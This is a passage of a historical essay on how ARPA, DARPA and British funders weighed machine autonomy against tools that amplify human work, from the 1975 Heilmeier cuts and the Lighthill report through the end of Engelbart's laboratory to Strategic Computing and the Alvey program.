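The first two of these would have automated narrow listening tasks, and none was a weapon. Licklider listed one or two goals of his own for each of IPTO's programs. For AI he chose a system to guide poorly trained maintenance workers through the repair of complex equipment, which is amplification. But he also wanted automatic interpretation of photographs. Both men's lists mixed automation and amplification, and they disagreed mainly about how soon research should produce useful results and whether a customer had to exist first.

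Pressure for quick results hurt one of the most ambitious forms of autonomy. Licklider regarded automatic programming, in which computers would write software, as the main hope for fundamentally solving the Defense Department's software problem. Heilmeier's office pressed IPTO to put less emphasis on fully automatic programming because it was long-term research, and an influential congressional staff member also opposed it.

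After another meeting with Heilmeier, Licklider added the director's instructions. ARPA would stop funding AI as open-ended research. Most projects would have to test whether AI could already meet real defense needs. IPTO was to ask other agencies, such as the NSF, to pay for more of the basic work. The total AI budget would stay the same for the time being, but it now had to cover applications too. IPTO would extend some contracts for only about six months while the laboratories changed direction.

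A new program called Intelligent Terminals escaped this pressure. It was in the same part of the budget as AI, but its money was separate from the fixed total and Heilmeier's instructions did not apply to it. Licklider explained that its planners had made its applications and its transfer to users "clear and definite". He didn't describe the terminals, but people use terminals to work with computers, so the program probably leaned toward amplification. Being new may also have helped, since IPTO's advanced memory program was nearly all new and avoided the same kind of pressure, even though part of it was highly speculative.

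Licklider ended by proposing a compromise in which IPTO would keep paying for major advances but spend much more on putting them into use, with industrial contractors and military laboratories joining the universities in the work. He conceded that basic computer science had probably been "playing so much to itself". He also thought he could do little to resist from inside ARPA, where his choice was to "leave and fight or stay and join".

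The new policy affected McCarthy within months. In August 1975 IPTO gave him an initial response to his latest proposal for Stanford. He had asked for considerably more than the budget allowed, and ARPA's headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning because mathematical proofs had little to do with tangible defense problems. IPTO preferred his reoriented plans for computer vision. Two days later Dave Russell, Licklider's colleague at IPTO, told him a decision would have to wait for a budget review with the director.

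### Did the military want autonomy?

When the Pentagon began to insist on military usefulness, open-ended AI research suffered most. If the military-demand explanation were right, AI should have done well. Licklider's remark about weapons gives the explanation some support, since it suggests that officials found autonomous weapons easier to imagine than intelligent help for a mechanic. But they weren't willing to wait for those weapons. Heilmeier demanded an identifiable military customer, and it was easier to find one for Intelligent Terminals than for theorem proving.

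The measurable-results explanation only partly fits these years. Visible programs with definite goals were easier to justify to Congress, as Roberts found with both speech and computer networks, and anyone can score a machine at reading Morse code. But the speech program also had numerical targets, and it didn't get its next five years of funding even though HARPY met them, at least by Reddy's account. Heilmeier's demand that AI researchers test their work against defense needs burdened a field that had faced few such tests. Measurable goals helped Roberts start the speech program, but they didn't protect it once money was short and the new director wanted a military customer for the work.

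### The Lighthill report

British AI researchers faced a similar challenge, although they had no military sponsor. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, to survey the field. The council published his report in 1973.

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that replace people in specific tasks, such as recognizing printed characters or guiding a missile. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called a bridge between the other two, consisted mainly of building robots with general abilities. He respected the aims of A and C, though their progress had disappointed him, but he saw little value in B. One reason was the "combinatorial explosion." The number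 of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of a problem that methods which work on toy examples fail on real ones.

By these definitions, Lighthill was willing to support autonomy for a particular job but opposed research on autonomy in general. His scheme had no separate category for tools that help people think.

The council printed replies with the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the middle category as basic research in its own right, and Donald Michie, who led the robot work at Edinburgh, also defended the field. In a review the following year, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific purpose, studying how problems can be solved, whether or not the results explained brains or had an immediate use. This was a strong reply to the classification, but search remained difficult. Three years after the report, HARPY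 made search manageable by restricting what a person could say to it.

The council then withdrew its support for Edinburgh's robot project, the best known in Britain, though smaller AI groups elsewhere continued. The British cuts therefore affected robots, the most autonomous machines that AI researchers were building.

The Lighthill report's influence in the United States is uncertain. According to the National Research Council, it prompted the Defense Department to set up a panel, the American Study Group, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. The panel's work informed Heilmeier, and ARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. But the AI researcher Saul Amarel later said of the report that "it didn't affect this country". Lighthill may have given ARPA's critics of robotics a respected ally, but the demand for relevance had begun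 earlier, with Roberts's budget line and the Mansfield Amendment.

### How deep the cuts went

The surviving figures show that funding for the leading American AI laboratories fell much less in the middle and late 1970s than the period's common name, the first AI winter, suggests. The National Research Council found that ARPA's money for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", although it gives no annual totals for them. Heilmeier's instructions of 1975 held the AI budget level, but American consumer prices rose by about 9 percent that year, so the money bought less. Basic research lost even more, because the same budget now had to pay for applications too.

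Other parts of the field did worse. The speech groups lost a program worth $3 million a year, a large sum compared with the roughly $5 million a year ARPA had averaged on basic AI research. SRI had committed heavily to robotics and suffered when ARPA lost interest in that work. Roberts recalled that IPTO's overall budget also dipped for a few years after he left, because Licklider and others had trouble selling its programs to ARPA's new directors.

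So research on machine autonomy had no special protection in the 1970s. Robotics, automatic programming and formal reasoning all lost support or came under pressure, and ARPA was most skeptical of the research furthest from a present use. The main AI centers were probably protected by their position. They had received large grants for a decade, their members helped set the speech program's targets and sat on the panel that reviewed the field, and the head of IPTO privately warned them of the director's plans and arranged for them to argue their case. This is better evidence for the field-building explanation than for a military preference for autonomy. Researchers on human-computer interaction were only beginning to form a comparable discipline, and in the same years ARPA stopped funding Engelbart's laboratory.

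## Why Engelbart's laboratory lost its money, 1968–1977

Few ARPA contractors were as devoted to amplification as Engelbart's laboratory at SRI, the Augmentation Research Center (ARC), so if ARPA preferred autonomy, its treatment of ARC should show it. The laboratory lost its research money in the mid-1970s, and in 1977 SRI sold the laboratory's software to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Accounts differ on when and why ARPA withdrew.

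### People and tools together

Engelbart set out his plan in a 1962 SRI report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. By augmentation he meant "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and solve it (quoted in Bardini and Friedewald, *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, 2002). He argued that this capability depends on much more than native intelligence, including a person's tools, the language they use to think about a problem, their working methods, and the training needed to use all of these.

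In a later memoir of the laboratory, introduced by his former colleague Charles Irby (*Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*), Engelbart called the technology the "tool system" and everything else, including customs and the way organizations run, the "human system". He thought engineers had let the tool system drive the combined system.

In his 1962 plan, Engelbart used an office memo to show how the two systems affect each other (Rheingold, 1985). Writing a memo draws on a hierarchy of abilities, with deciding what it should achieve near the top, gathering facts and framing an argument in the middle, and typing and mailing at the bottom. He imagined replacing the typewriter with a machine that made revision quick. The writer could then update working notes as ideas changed and manage more complicated ways of working. Those new methods would in turn create a need for other tools, while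 a better machine would achieve much less if its users kept their old habits.

The theory implied that sponsors would have to be patient. A new tool would show its full value only after people had changed their methods to suit it, and Engelbart thought such changes normally took generations. He hoped to speed them up by "bootstrapping". The laboratory would build a tool, use it for its own work, fix the faults, and use the improved version to build the next one.

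Engelbart began with text editing because his staff constantly wrote reports, memos and software. Around 1970 they used the system to rewrite its own software for a new computer. Programmers wrote the new code on the old machine and translated it into instructions for the new one. They then sent it over the ARPANET to the University of Utah, which already had a suitable computer, and tested it there.

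Bootstrapping also gave military sponsors early results. Its weakness was that the first users were the designers themselves, who had unusual skills and strong reasons to persevere.

### Who paid

Engelbart had trouble explaining his plan to people in established fields. In *Douglas Engelbart*, an oral history by Adams and Lowood (1987), he remembered a researcher accusing him of giving "fancy names" to information retrieval. In *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (Eklund, 1994), he recalled that the National Institute of Mental Health rejected his application because he needed sophisticated programming and Palo Alto was too far from the centers of computer expertise.

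SRI's managers had doubts of their own. When Licklider's first ARPA contract arrived in 1963, they put someone else in charge of the project and told Engelbart to speak to its staff only when his boss was in the room. After an unproductive first year using the computer in Santa Monica, Licklider offered only enough money for Engelbart and one or two others. Robert Taylor, then a program manager at NASA, rescued the project with $80,000.

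| Sponsor | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | several years from 1959 | about half the cost of Engelbart's initial study; SRI paid the rest |
| ARPA, first contract | 1963 | a couple of hundred thousand dollars |
| ARPA, later support | from the mid-1960s | about $1 million for a time-shared computer, then about $500,000 a year |
| NASA | about 1964 to 1969 | $80,000 at first |
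| Rome Air Development Center (Air Force) | by 1967 to 1977 | unknown |

The later ARPA figures come from Rheingold. ARC's half a million dollars a year was generous for a group of about 17 people, but it was only about a fifth of Project MAC's budget and less than 3 percent of the 1967 appropriation for IPTO, ARPA's computing office.

### NLS and the 1968 demonstration

The laboratory's main product was NLS, short for "online system". It stored a document as an outline of separate statements, each with its own address. A user could display only the first line of each statement, or only the statements that contained a certain word. Links led to particular passages in other documents. *Man-Computer 'Partnerships' Explored* (Haavind, 1969) describes designers at the laboratory working on parts of a design at television monitors, with one hand on a five-key device and the other on a "mouse".

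ARC chose the mouse by experiment. Its researchers attached several pointing devices to a workstation and measured how quickly people could select items on the screen, including time spent correcting errors. People were consistently fastest with the mouse. The researchers left the other devices attached for some months, but everyone chose the mouse.

On December 9, 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco. He sat on stage and operated a computer at SRI, about 30 miles away, while a projector showed his display on a 20-foot screen. During the 90-minute session he sorted a shopping list into categories, followed links and explained the mouse. He also worked on a shared display with a colleague at SRI, whose face appeared in part of the screen. Engelbart paid for the expensive equipment with research money. In his memoir he wrote that his contacts at ARPA and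 NASA effectively told him "Don't tell me!", because a failure would have caused trouble for everyone.

The audience was enthralled, but few tried to build on what they had seen. Engelbart told Eklund that visitors would say "Wow" and then treat NLS as unconnected to their future.

ARPA remained interested in Engelbart's laboratory after the 1968 demonstration. The Computer History Museum dates the start of the laboratory's difficulties to 1969, when Taylor left the agency and its funding policies tightened. But Engelbart credited Taylor's successor, Lawrence Roberts, with continuing to foster ARPA's support. Engelbart remembered the staff growing steadily from about 18 in 1969 to about 45 in 1976. Other estimates differ, and Bardini and Friedewald put the 1969 number at about 30, but none suggests that the laboratory shrank soon after the demonstration.

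### A library for the ARPANET

When Taylor first mentioned a computer network in 1966, Engelbart wondered why anyone would want one. By April 1967 he had changed his mind, and at a meeting of ARPA's contractors he offered on the spot to run an information center for the network's users, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. His staff were unhappy that he had volunteered them for the work.

The Network Information Center (NIC) was to collect technical documents, send out copies and answer questions. Engelbart saw it as the next stage of bootstrapping, because it would bring NLS to computer professionals outside his laboratory. Many other contractors wanted only a library. Some saw little need for even a library, while others expected the center to lead in developing rules for the whole network. ARPA gave Engelbart no specific instructions about which services to offer.

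The disagreement became serious after the NIC went online in late 1971. Engelbart had built a mail system and a Journal, a permanent archive that gave each document a number so later documents could link to it. He required staff to record every message, and the Journal gained more than 30,000 entries in five years. One employee could never bring himself to write in it because the entries were permanent. Engelbart hoped the whole network would work this way, but its other users already had simple mail programs that met their needs.

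Richard Watson, one of ARC's managers, described the damage in memos that Bardini and Friedewald found in the laboratory's archive. In January 1972 he reported that people at a network meeting regarded ARC and the NIC as "somewhat of a joke". In October 1973 he wrote that his colleagues had tended to see the network's needs "in NLS terms" and therefore failed to meet some of them. ARC often put its research ahead of the NIC's priorities. NLS kept changing as the research advanced, which made it hard to provide a stable service.

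Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the NIC, replied that her group was a "foster child" and that other staff treated its members as a nuisance. She wanted the center to have equal standing, and thought information retrieval for a network could become its own research field.

ARPA shared the blame. Watson complained that it had given almost no guidance about what it wanted or how much it would pay. It had not even set up a procedure for telling the NIC when new sites joined the network.

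### Staff experiments and departures

In January 1972 Engelbart divided the staff into four groups and required them to meet for at least two hours a week. The aim was to give employees a voice in the organization and help them develop as people. The groups first talked about raising children and their philosophies of life, but soon turned to ARC's unclear goals and to Engelbart, who in one group's view "goes off in a corner and hatches ideas". Some also objected that ARC was becoming a service operation. An outside consultant concluded that Engelbart's relations with his staff dominated the laboratory more than a leader's usually did.

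The experiment ended that September without settling these complaints. By then some employees had taken up Erhard Seminars Training, or EST, a commercial self-improvement course, and Engelbart had offered to pay half their fees. Jacques Vallée, who worked at the laboratory, gave the most dramatic account of what followed in a lightly fictionalized book, in which converts to EST pressured their colleagues. Bardini and Friedewald rely on it because they lacked Journal entries about these events. Vallée later stood by his story, and other former employees remembered the episode vividly, but the details are still anecdotal.

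The conflict at ARC can't explain the first major loss of staff, which came before the 1972 experiments. Bill English, who had built the mouse and directed the technical side of the 1968 demonstration, left in 1970 or 1971, as did Jeff Rulifson, an early NLS programmer. Both went to the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where Taylor was recruiting. According to Bardini and Friedewald, some important researchers at PARC also took EST courses, so an interest in such courses did not by itself ruin a computer laboratory.

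PARC could offer ARC's engineers jobs and a different idea of how people should use computers. Engelbart still believed in groups sharing a large computer, while his former colleagues wanted to give each person a whole machine. As a result, some of ARC's most capable people continued to work on amplification, but with a different sponsor and design.

### When ARPA withdrew

Bardini and Friedewald say that ARPA stopped funding ARC in 1974, while Rheingold says 1975. In an article, Engelbart described twelve years of continuous ARPA funding beginning in 1963, which also suggests 1975. Yet in his memoir he wrote that ARPA and the Air Force's Rome center provided significant support until 1977. From 1974, however, more of the money paid for work that other organizations had defined, such as the National Software Works, a project to give programmers access to software tools over the ARPANET. Engelbart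 wrote that his own line of research "virtually stopped".

ARPA probably stopped paying for Engelbart's research program in 1974 but kept paying for services and applications based on NLS. This reading, based on the memoir, best reconciles the dates. It would also explain how the laboratory could employ about 45 people in 1976 after supposedly losing its sponsor. Rheingold, however, reports that the staff shrank quickly after 1975, from a peak of 35.

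A surviving SRI proposal shows how the purpose of the money had changed. It asked ARPA to support the continued use of NLS by people ARPA would select. Tymshare, as ARC's subcontractor, would supply the computer service, called Office-1, and ARC's staff would provide technical help. The Defense Department could thus keep buying a service that amplified human work without paying for research on how to improve it.

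George Heilmeier can't have caused a change that began in 1974, because he didn't become ARPA's director until January 1975. Steven Lukasik held the post until December 1974, as he confirmed in *DARPA Director Steven Lukasik* (2007). Heilmeier may have ended whatever research support remained. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes him as continuing a move away from basic research that had started before he arrived.

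Licklider, Engelbart's first patron at ARPA, also returned to run IPTO in 1974, according to Kita. No evidence shows that he ordered the change, and he too struggled with the agency's new priorities. He couldn't get funding for a research program he proposed on management information, a subject close to ARC's interests. Evidently, putting an advocate of amplification in charge of the computing office was not enough to protect this kind of work.

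SRI made the final decision to give up the laboratory. Most of SRI's laboratories consisted of small, changing groups that found their own contracts, which Engelbart compared to a "farmers' market", but ARC needed a permanent team to maintain one large system and serve outside customers. In 1976 SRI removed him as director and prepared to close the laboratory. He and his colleagues persuaded it to auction NLS instead, and Tymshare won. Many of the remaining staff left for Xerox, but Engelbart recalled that 20 or more did not have that option. He went with the system to Tymshare, where managers who had heard that he was unreliable would not let him talk to customers.

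### Did AI push ARC aside?

There is little direct evidence that AI researchers opposed Engelbart's funding. Before ARC existed, he tried to interest Allen Newell's group in his ideas. He told Adams and Lowood that the group saw no reason to build special aids for people if machines were going to be so smart. This difference in aims doesn't show that anyone in the group later tried to take away his funding.

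In an interview late in life, Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart*, Engelbart recalled other research groups saying that his work "could be done better with microcomputers or through machine-based artificial intelligence". The article says that unfavorable peer review had cost him all his SRI funding by 1979. That date must be wrong, because SRI had sold NLS two years earlier. The account also concerns SRI's support, not a decision at ARPA. Microcomputers were a rival way to amplify people's abilities, so only part of the criticism favored autonomy.

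In 1994 Engelbart told Eklund that many researchers had thought he was on the wrong track. He remembered complaints that NLS was too complex and that other people had better ways to use displays, but he didn't mention AI. Bardini and Friedewald used the laboratory's archive, but they don't quote any letter or memo from an ARPA manager that rejects ARC in favor of AI.

SRI's robot researchers, who built Shakey, provide stronger evidence against a simple preference for autonomy. They worked at the same institute as Engelbart's group, also depended on ARPA, and lost support in the same decade. If ARPA had been moving money from amplification to autonomy, their funding should have grown.

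ARC lacked the academic protection that the leading AI centers had. MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford could offer professorships and a steady supply of students, while SRI depended on selling research contracts. Engelbart had avoided universities because he expected them to deny promotion to a junior professor with an unpopular subject. He was probably right about that in 1957, but his choice left his field without an academic base when ARPA's priorities changed. This supports the field-building explanation, though it explains only why ARC was vulnerable, not why ARPA acted when it did.

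A lack of measurable results may also explain why ARC lost its funding. ARC could show that a mouse was faster than other pointing devices, but it had no measure like HARPY's error rate to show that a team with NLS solved problems better than a team without it. Its confidence in NLS as a whole came mainly from years of using it. Still, HARPY's error rate did not save the speech program, so a similar measure might not have saved ARC.

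### The users and the violin

Neglect of users is the best documented of ARC's failures because Watson and Feinler described it in memos while the laboratory was still operating. They supported the system and had no reason to invent problems with it. Their evidence explains why NLS spread slowly and why ARC's reputation suffered, but it doesn't prove that ARPA withdrew its funding for the same reason.

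Critics often blame the difficulty of learning NLS, and some use Alan Kay's comparison of it to a violin, which few people wish to learn. Kay, a computer scientist at PARC who had used NLS as a visitor, made the comparison to defend the system. In a message to an online discussion, *History of Computing*, he wrote that if someone invented the violin or the bicycle today, people would reject it because it takes some learning. He estimated that a new user of NLS needed about 10 hours to become reasonably fluent. The mouse and keyset together gave 127 commands, and beginners learned them by typing abbreviations such as MP for "move paragraph".

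Kay thought the effort of learning NLS made sense for people who used it for many hours every day. Engelbart agreed, and compared an easy system to a tricycle, which takes no practice to balance but doesn't go very far. His young children had learned the keyset in less than a week. At a 1995 symposium he said that nobody would ski or windsurf if people insisted on activities that were easy to learn (*Vannevar Bush Symposium 1995 Closing Panel*). Kay replied that PARC had made "a complete mistake" in assuming that children needed a simple interface, since children will spend hours becoming expert at things they enjoy (Traction Software, *Tricycles vs. Training Wheels*).

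This is a good defense of NLS as Kay knew it, but most outsiders used a different version. Kay noted in *History of Computing* that the laboratory's own machine responded in less than a second with 17 people sharing it. Users elsewhere reached NLS over slow connections, some through typewriter terminals. According to the Computer History Museum, many found the system hard to learn and turned to simpler, faster tools to get the NIC's information. ARC eventually gave up its own fast displays so that its staff would experience the same service as their customers. By the mid-1970s NLS could combine text and illustrations on a page, but a customer needed a terminal costing $10,000 to $15,000 to see them.

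In June 1974 a member of ARC's staff visited the Air Force's Rome center, which sponsored the laboratory and was also a customer for NLS. The visitor's *Trip report to RADC* (1974) noted with some surprise that people there had few real complaints about NLS itself. It suggested that they might be using only a small part of the system, and that they were preoccupied with problems with their terminals and the equipment connecting them to the network.

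## Strategic Computing and its rivals abroad, 1983–1993

By the late 1970s DARPA was pressing AI laboratories for practical results and had stopped funding Engelbart's research. In 1983 it committed about $1 billion over ten years to Strategic Computing, a program to build intelligent machines. AI researchers had made progress, especially with expert systems, but the funding also depended on Japan's Fifth Generation research plan and President Reagan's military budget.

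### Japan and the Reagan budget

Robert Kahn became director of IPTO in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. The budget had recovered to $82 million by 1982, but he wanted much more for three fields he thought were ready for rapid progress: microelectronics, computers with many processors working at once, and AI. As Roland notes, Kahn overlooked the personal computer, which companies were about to use to bring amplification to a mass market.

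In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to develop a "Fifth Generation" of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and single-chip processors. The ministry proposed to fit far more onto each chip and produce machines capable of human intelligence. Many Americans took the announcement seriously because Japanese companies were already challenging American makers of cars and consumer electronics, and were gaining in memory chips.

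Robert Cooper, who had become DARPA's director that July, was less worried. He thought Japan mainly wanted machines that could translate languages. He and Kahn visited the project and concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States in AI and were taking the wrong approach. But Cooper recognized that the project would help him ask for money.

Congress was more alarmed than DARPA. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, one of the creators of DENDRAL, published a book with the writer Pamela McCorduck warning that Japan was about to take a commanding lead in AI, and he repeated the warning to a House committee. That April a senior congressional staff member, Anthony Battista, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and advised him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting to start Strategic Computing. Most Western evaluations later judged the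 Fifth Generation project a failure, or at least unproductive, according to *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland's book. Cooper's private assessment of the Japanese threat was therefore more accurate than the one that helped him get his budget.

The Pentagon had money to spend. Before leaving office, President Jimmy Carter recommended a $26.4 billion increase in the 1982 defense budget, and Ronald Reagan asked for another $32.6 billion. Cooper, who was also an assistant secretary of defense, helped plan the buildup.

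### Kahn's expedition and Cooper's applications

Kahn's first proposal, in September 1982, called for about $650 million to $730 million over six years. He wanted to develop general abilities, such as understanding speech and images, which the military could later adapt to particular jobs. He expected only one or two of those jobs to come within reach within the six years. He liked to say that asking for precise results in advance was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find.

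Cooper had run a NASA center and wanted goals, dates and milestones. Members of Congress and their aides told him that a request for hundreds of millions of new dollars needed a clear, hard-hitting case. He also needed support from the armed services. Few admirals or generals would fight for faster chips, but they might support a system that helped a pilot hit a target. In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox PARC, rewrite the plan with military applications at the front.

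| Application | Service | Intended use | Who takes the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Scout 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h and report back | The machine |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Help a pilot plan, assess threats and monitor the aircraft | Mostly the pilot |
| Battle management | Navy | Predict enemy actions, propose and compare strikes, explain the reasoning | The commander and staff |

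Kahn and Cooper disagreed about how research advances. Kahn thought better chips would allow better computers, which would run AI and lead to useful applications. Cooper thought a demanding application would drive the other research. The final plan included both ideas but did not settle how a contractor could design a vehicle around software that had not yet been written.

The applications were more prominent in the sales pitch than in the budget. In a May 1983 draft, Kahn allotted them $130.5 million of the $689 million planned for the first phase, or about 19 percent. This split is good evidence for part of the measurable-results explanation. Cooper needed something that legislators and officers could picture, so he used the applications to raise money for research they could not picture.

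### The land vehicle

The program's one fully autonomous machine was a land vehicle for the Army. Kahn had first proposed an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had its own secret research on underwater navigation, so he reluctantly agreed to one on land. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager in charge, had a background in robotics and would have preferred a vehicle that walked, but his colleagues persuaded him that wheels would be much easier.

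The technical goals were far beyond existing machines. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need to execute at least 10 billion instructions per second, about 250 times as many as computers could then handle. The vehicle would also need an expert system with some 6,500 rules that could perform 7,000 rule applications per second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and performed 50 to 100 applications per second.

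In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract, with an option for another $6 million. Other contractors worked on vision and route planning with separate funds. Martin built an eight-wheeled vehicle ten feet high, with a video camera at the front, and tested it near Denver. One part of the software found the edges of the road in the camera's images and calculated a line down the middle. A second part compared that line with earlier ones, rejected it if it looked unreliable, and otherwise plotted a path. A third compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and steered.

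| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow about 1 km of nearly straight paved road, with the vision system in control at least 75 percent of the time | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, 870 m of it under visual control |
| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp curve, turn around and return | Passed |
| Summer 1987 | Choose a route from a digital map and drive it across country | Steered around gullies, bushes and steep slopes |
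| November 1987 | Average 10 km/h on the road, with a top speed of 20 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h and avoided trash cans at up to 8 km/h |

The vehicle made its first run at walking pace, which DARPA said was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. It improved over the next two years, but its top speed on the road in 1987 was still only a third of the speed planned for rough country.

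Detecting the road was much harder than Martin or Kelly had expected. The software performed differently from month to month and even from one test to the next. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, and dirt tracked onto the pavement by heavy vehicles confused it, as did the low fall sun glittering off polished pebbles in the road surface.

### What the deadlines did

DARPA made a late addition to its schedule, a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the one originally planned as the first. Roland suggests that the agency may have wanted something to show during congressional budget hearings. Martin had no time to try experimental equipment, so it bought most of the components off the shelf. DARPA was also slow to sign contracts with the research groups whose work was supposed to guide the vehicle. Two of them, including MIT, did not receive their contracts until August 1985, three months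 after the first road test.

The deadlines also influenced which methods Martin used. One version of its road-following software assumed flat ground. It was fast enough for the tests but inaccurate, and it failed on hills. Another version handled hills but not curves. The University of Maryland, which wrote the software, had a version that handled both, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, so Martin postponed using it. An observer from a company that supported the program worried that the demonstrations were encouraging Martin to cut corners.

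DARPA had intended university researchers to try out their own software on the vehicle, but Martin needed it for rehearsals and ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon feared that the program's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos". His university converted a Chevrolet van into Navlab, which carried computers and graduate students on board. In early tests it moved at 10 centimeters per second, which let the researchers study problems that Martin had to neglect in its pursuit of speed, such as how best to divide an image into parts.

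The deadlines did have some benefits, because they forced the defense contractor Martin Marietta and several universities to make their software work together on a real road. By 1987 the vehicle was using Carnegie Mellon's programs for detecting obstacles and planning paths. But on November 6, 1987, the day after its most successful demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but complained that much of its work was "shopping" for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and ended the vehicle's development. As with the HARPY speech system a decade earlier, meeting the targets did not save the program. *ARPA and SCI* nevertheless traces DARPA's later driverless-vehicle races partly to this work.

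Road tests could measure speed and distance, which made autonomy easy to show to Congress and the press. They were less useful for judging whether the vehicle could do as well on another road, a question Kelly's critics thought mattered more. The measurements helped the vehicle win attention, but they also gave researchers a reason to object to how DARPA was spending the money.

### Help for pilots and admirals

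The Pilot's Associate was a more ambitious version of the cockpit assistant described earlier. Its designers planned five expert systems that would work together. Four would deal with the mission plan, the condition of the aircraft, the surrounding situation and tactics, and the fifth would manage communication with the pilot. Engineers at an Air Force laboratory in Ohio did most of the planning in 1985 and 1986. One of them called the description of the work "almost philosophical", because it left contractors to discover the detailed requirements. Experienced flight crews advised on the design, and the developers improved it through a series of prototypes.

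The milestones were therefore looser than those for the land vehicle. DARPA expected that by 1993 expert systems would simulate 100 seconds of events in 20 seconds, so that a pilot could see the likely consequences of a choice before making it. In the May 1983 draft, Kahn also set a goal of recognizing 500 spoken words in a place as noisy as a cockpit.

Battle management consisted of two Navy projects. One put a system aboard ship to assess threats to an aircraft carrier group and recommend responses. It continued work that Allen Newell and his Carnegie Mellon colleagues had begun in the 1970s. Newell told Keith Uncapher, a longtime computing research manager, that the earlier system had contained no AI.

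The other project served the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. It too was to have five expert systems, for tasks such as tracking which ships were ready, comparing American and hostile forces, and simulating a campaign. The developers worked near the command center, in a room that received the same data as headquarters but could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried each version there and told the developers what to change. This was close to Engelbart's bootstrapping but, importantly, the users were not the designers.

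Both the Air Force and Navy projects depended on a general-purpose expert system that DARPA hoped to develop for all three applications. It was to have 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 of them per second. Two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, tried to produce the software and failed, and DARPA ended their contracts. Contractors for the applications had to write narrower, less powerful programs for each job.

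Research on communication with the user went better. Speech recognition and the understanding of written English both exceeded the numerical goals of the 1983 plan, and the Pilot's Associate used the speech work. DARPA had learned from the quarrel over HARPY. The National Research Council reports that this time DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance, and that annual evaluations helped good methods spread quickly. Scoring a machine's performance could evidently help human amplification too, when the machine's task was to understand its user.

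### Did the services want machines to act alone?

Two of Strategic Computing's three applications left a person in charge, and the armed forces did the most to define those two. This suggests that the armed forces did not mainly want machines to replace people. Air Force engineers planned the Pilot's Associate, and a senior general backed it. The Navy set the requirements for the systems at Pearl Harbor. The Army's vehicle, by contrast, owed its form largely to Kahn's search for a customer and Kelly's interest in robots.

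Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of researchers' fears of nuclear war, attacked Strategic Computing for developing "killer robots". According to Roland, military officers saw much the same thing in the plan and liked it, and the group's opposition improved the program's reputation at the Pentagon.

The applications are also only indirect evidence of military demand, because Cooper chose them partly to win over each service. Roland concludes that neither Cooper nor Kahn listened very carefully to what the services wanted. Robert Everett, who headed the defense research organization Mitre and sat on a panel that reviewed the plan, thought the services needed more than computing power. He wanted "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve". On balance, Strategic Computing weakens the explanation that military demand led funders to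 favor autonomy. The services accepted autonomy when DARPA offered it, but they put at least as much effort into systems that would advise people.

### Alvey's four areas

Britain also responded to the Fifth Generation project, with a program named after John Alvey, the British Telecom executive who led the inquiry that proposed it. In April 1983 the government accepted his committee's recommendation to support four areas: software engineering, very large-scale integrated circuits, man-machine interfaces and intelligent knowledge-based systems. The last term was a deliberate synonym for AI, according to the University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018). The program's aim was commercial, and in Parliament the government promised products that British companies could sell "in competition with the rest of the world" (Hansard, 1983).

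The plan was to spend £350 million, about £200 million of it from the government. Alvey's committee had wanted the state to pay 90 percent of the cost of some projects. Ministers refused to pay more than half the cost of any industrial work because they feared companies would otherwise have too little stake in it (Hansard, 1984). The Ministry of Defence contributed money and staff, and a minister explained that it considered all four areas relevant to defense (Hansard, 1988).

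Alvey is unusually useful for comparing autonomy with amplification because it gave AI and interfaces separate budgets within one program. *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994) lists how the government's money was divided.

| Area | Government money (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, including their design | 64.9 |
| Software engineering | 26.5 |
| Man-machine interface | 25.8 |
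| Large demonstration projects | 20.3 |
| Knowledge-based systems | 20.0 |
| Systems architecture | 11.7 |
| Infrastructure and communications | 7.2 |
| Total | 176.4 |

Interfaces received £5.8 million more than knowledge-based systems when systems architecture is excluded. But Alvey's accounts placed systems architecture under knowledge-based systems, which puts AI ahead by £5.9 million, so neither field was clearly the favorite. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1988) gives a much lower figure of £11.5 million for research on the interface between computers and their operators. The question was about psychology, so the answer may have left out more technical interface work.

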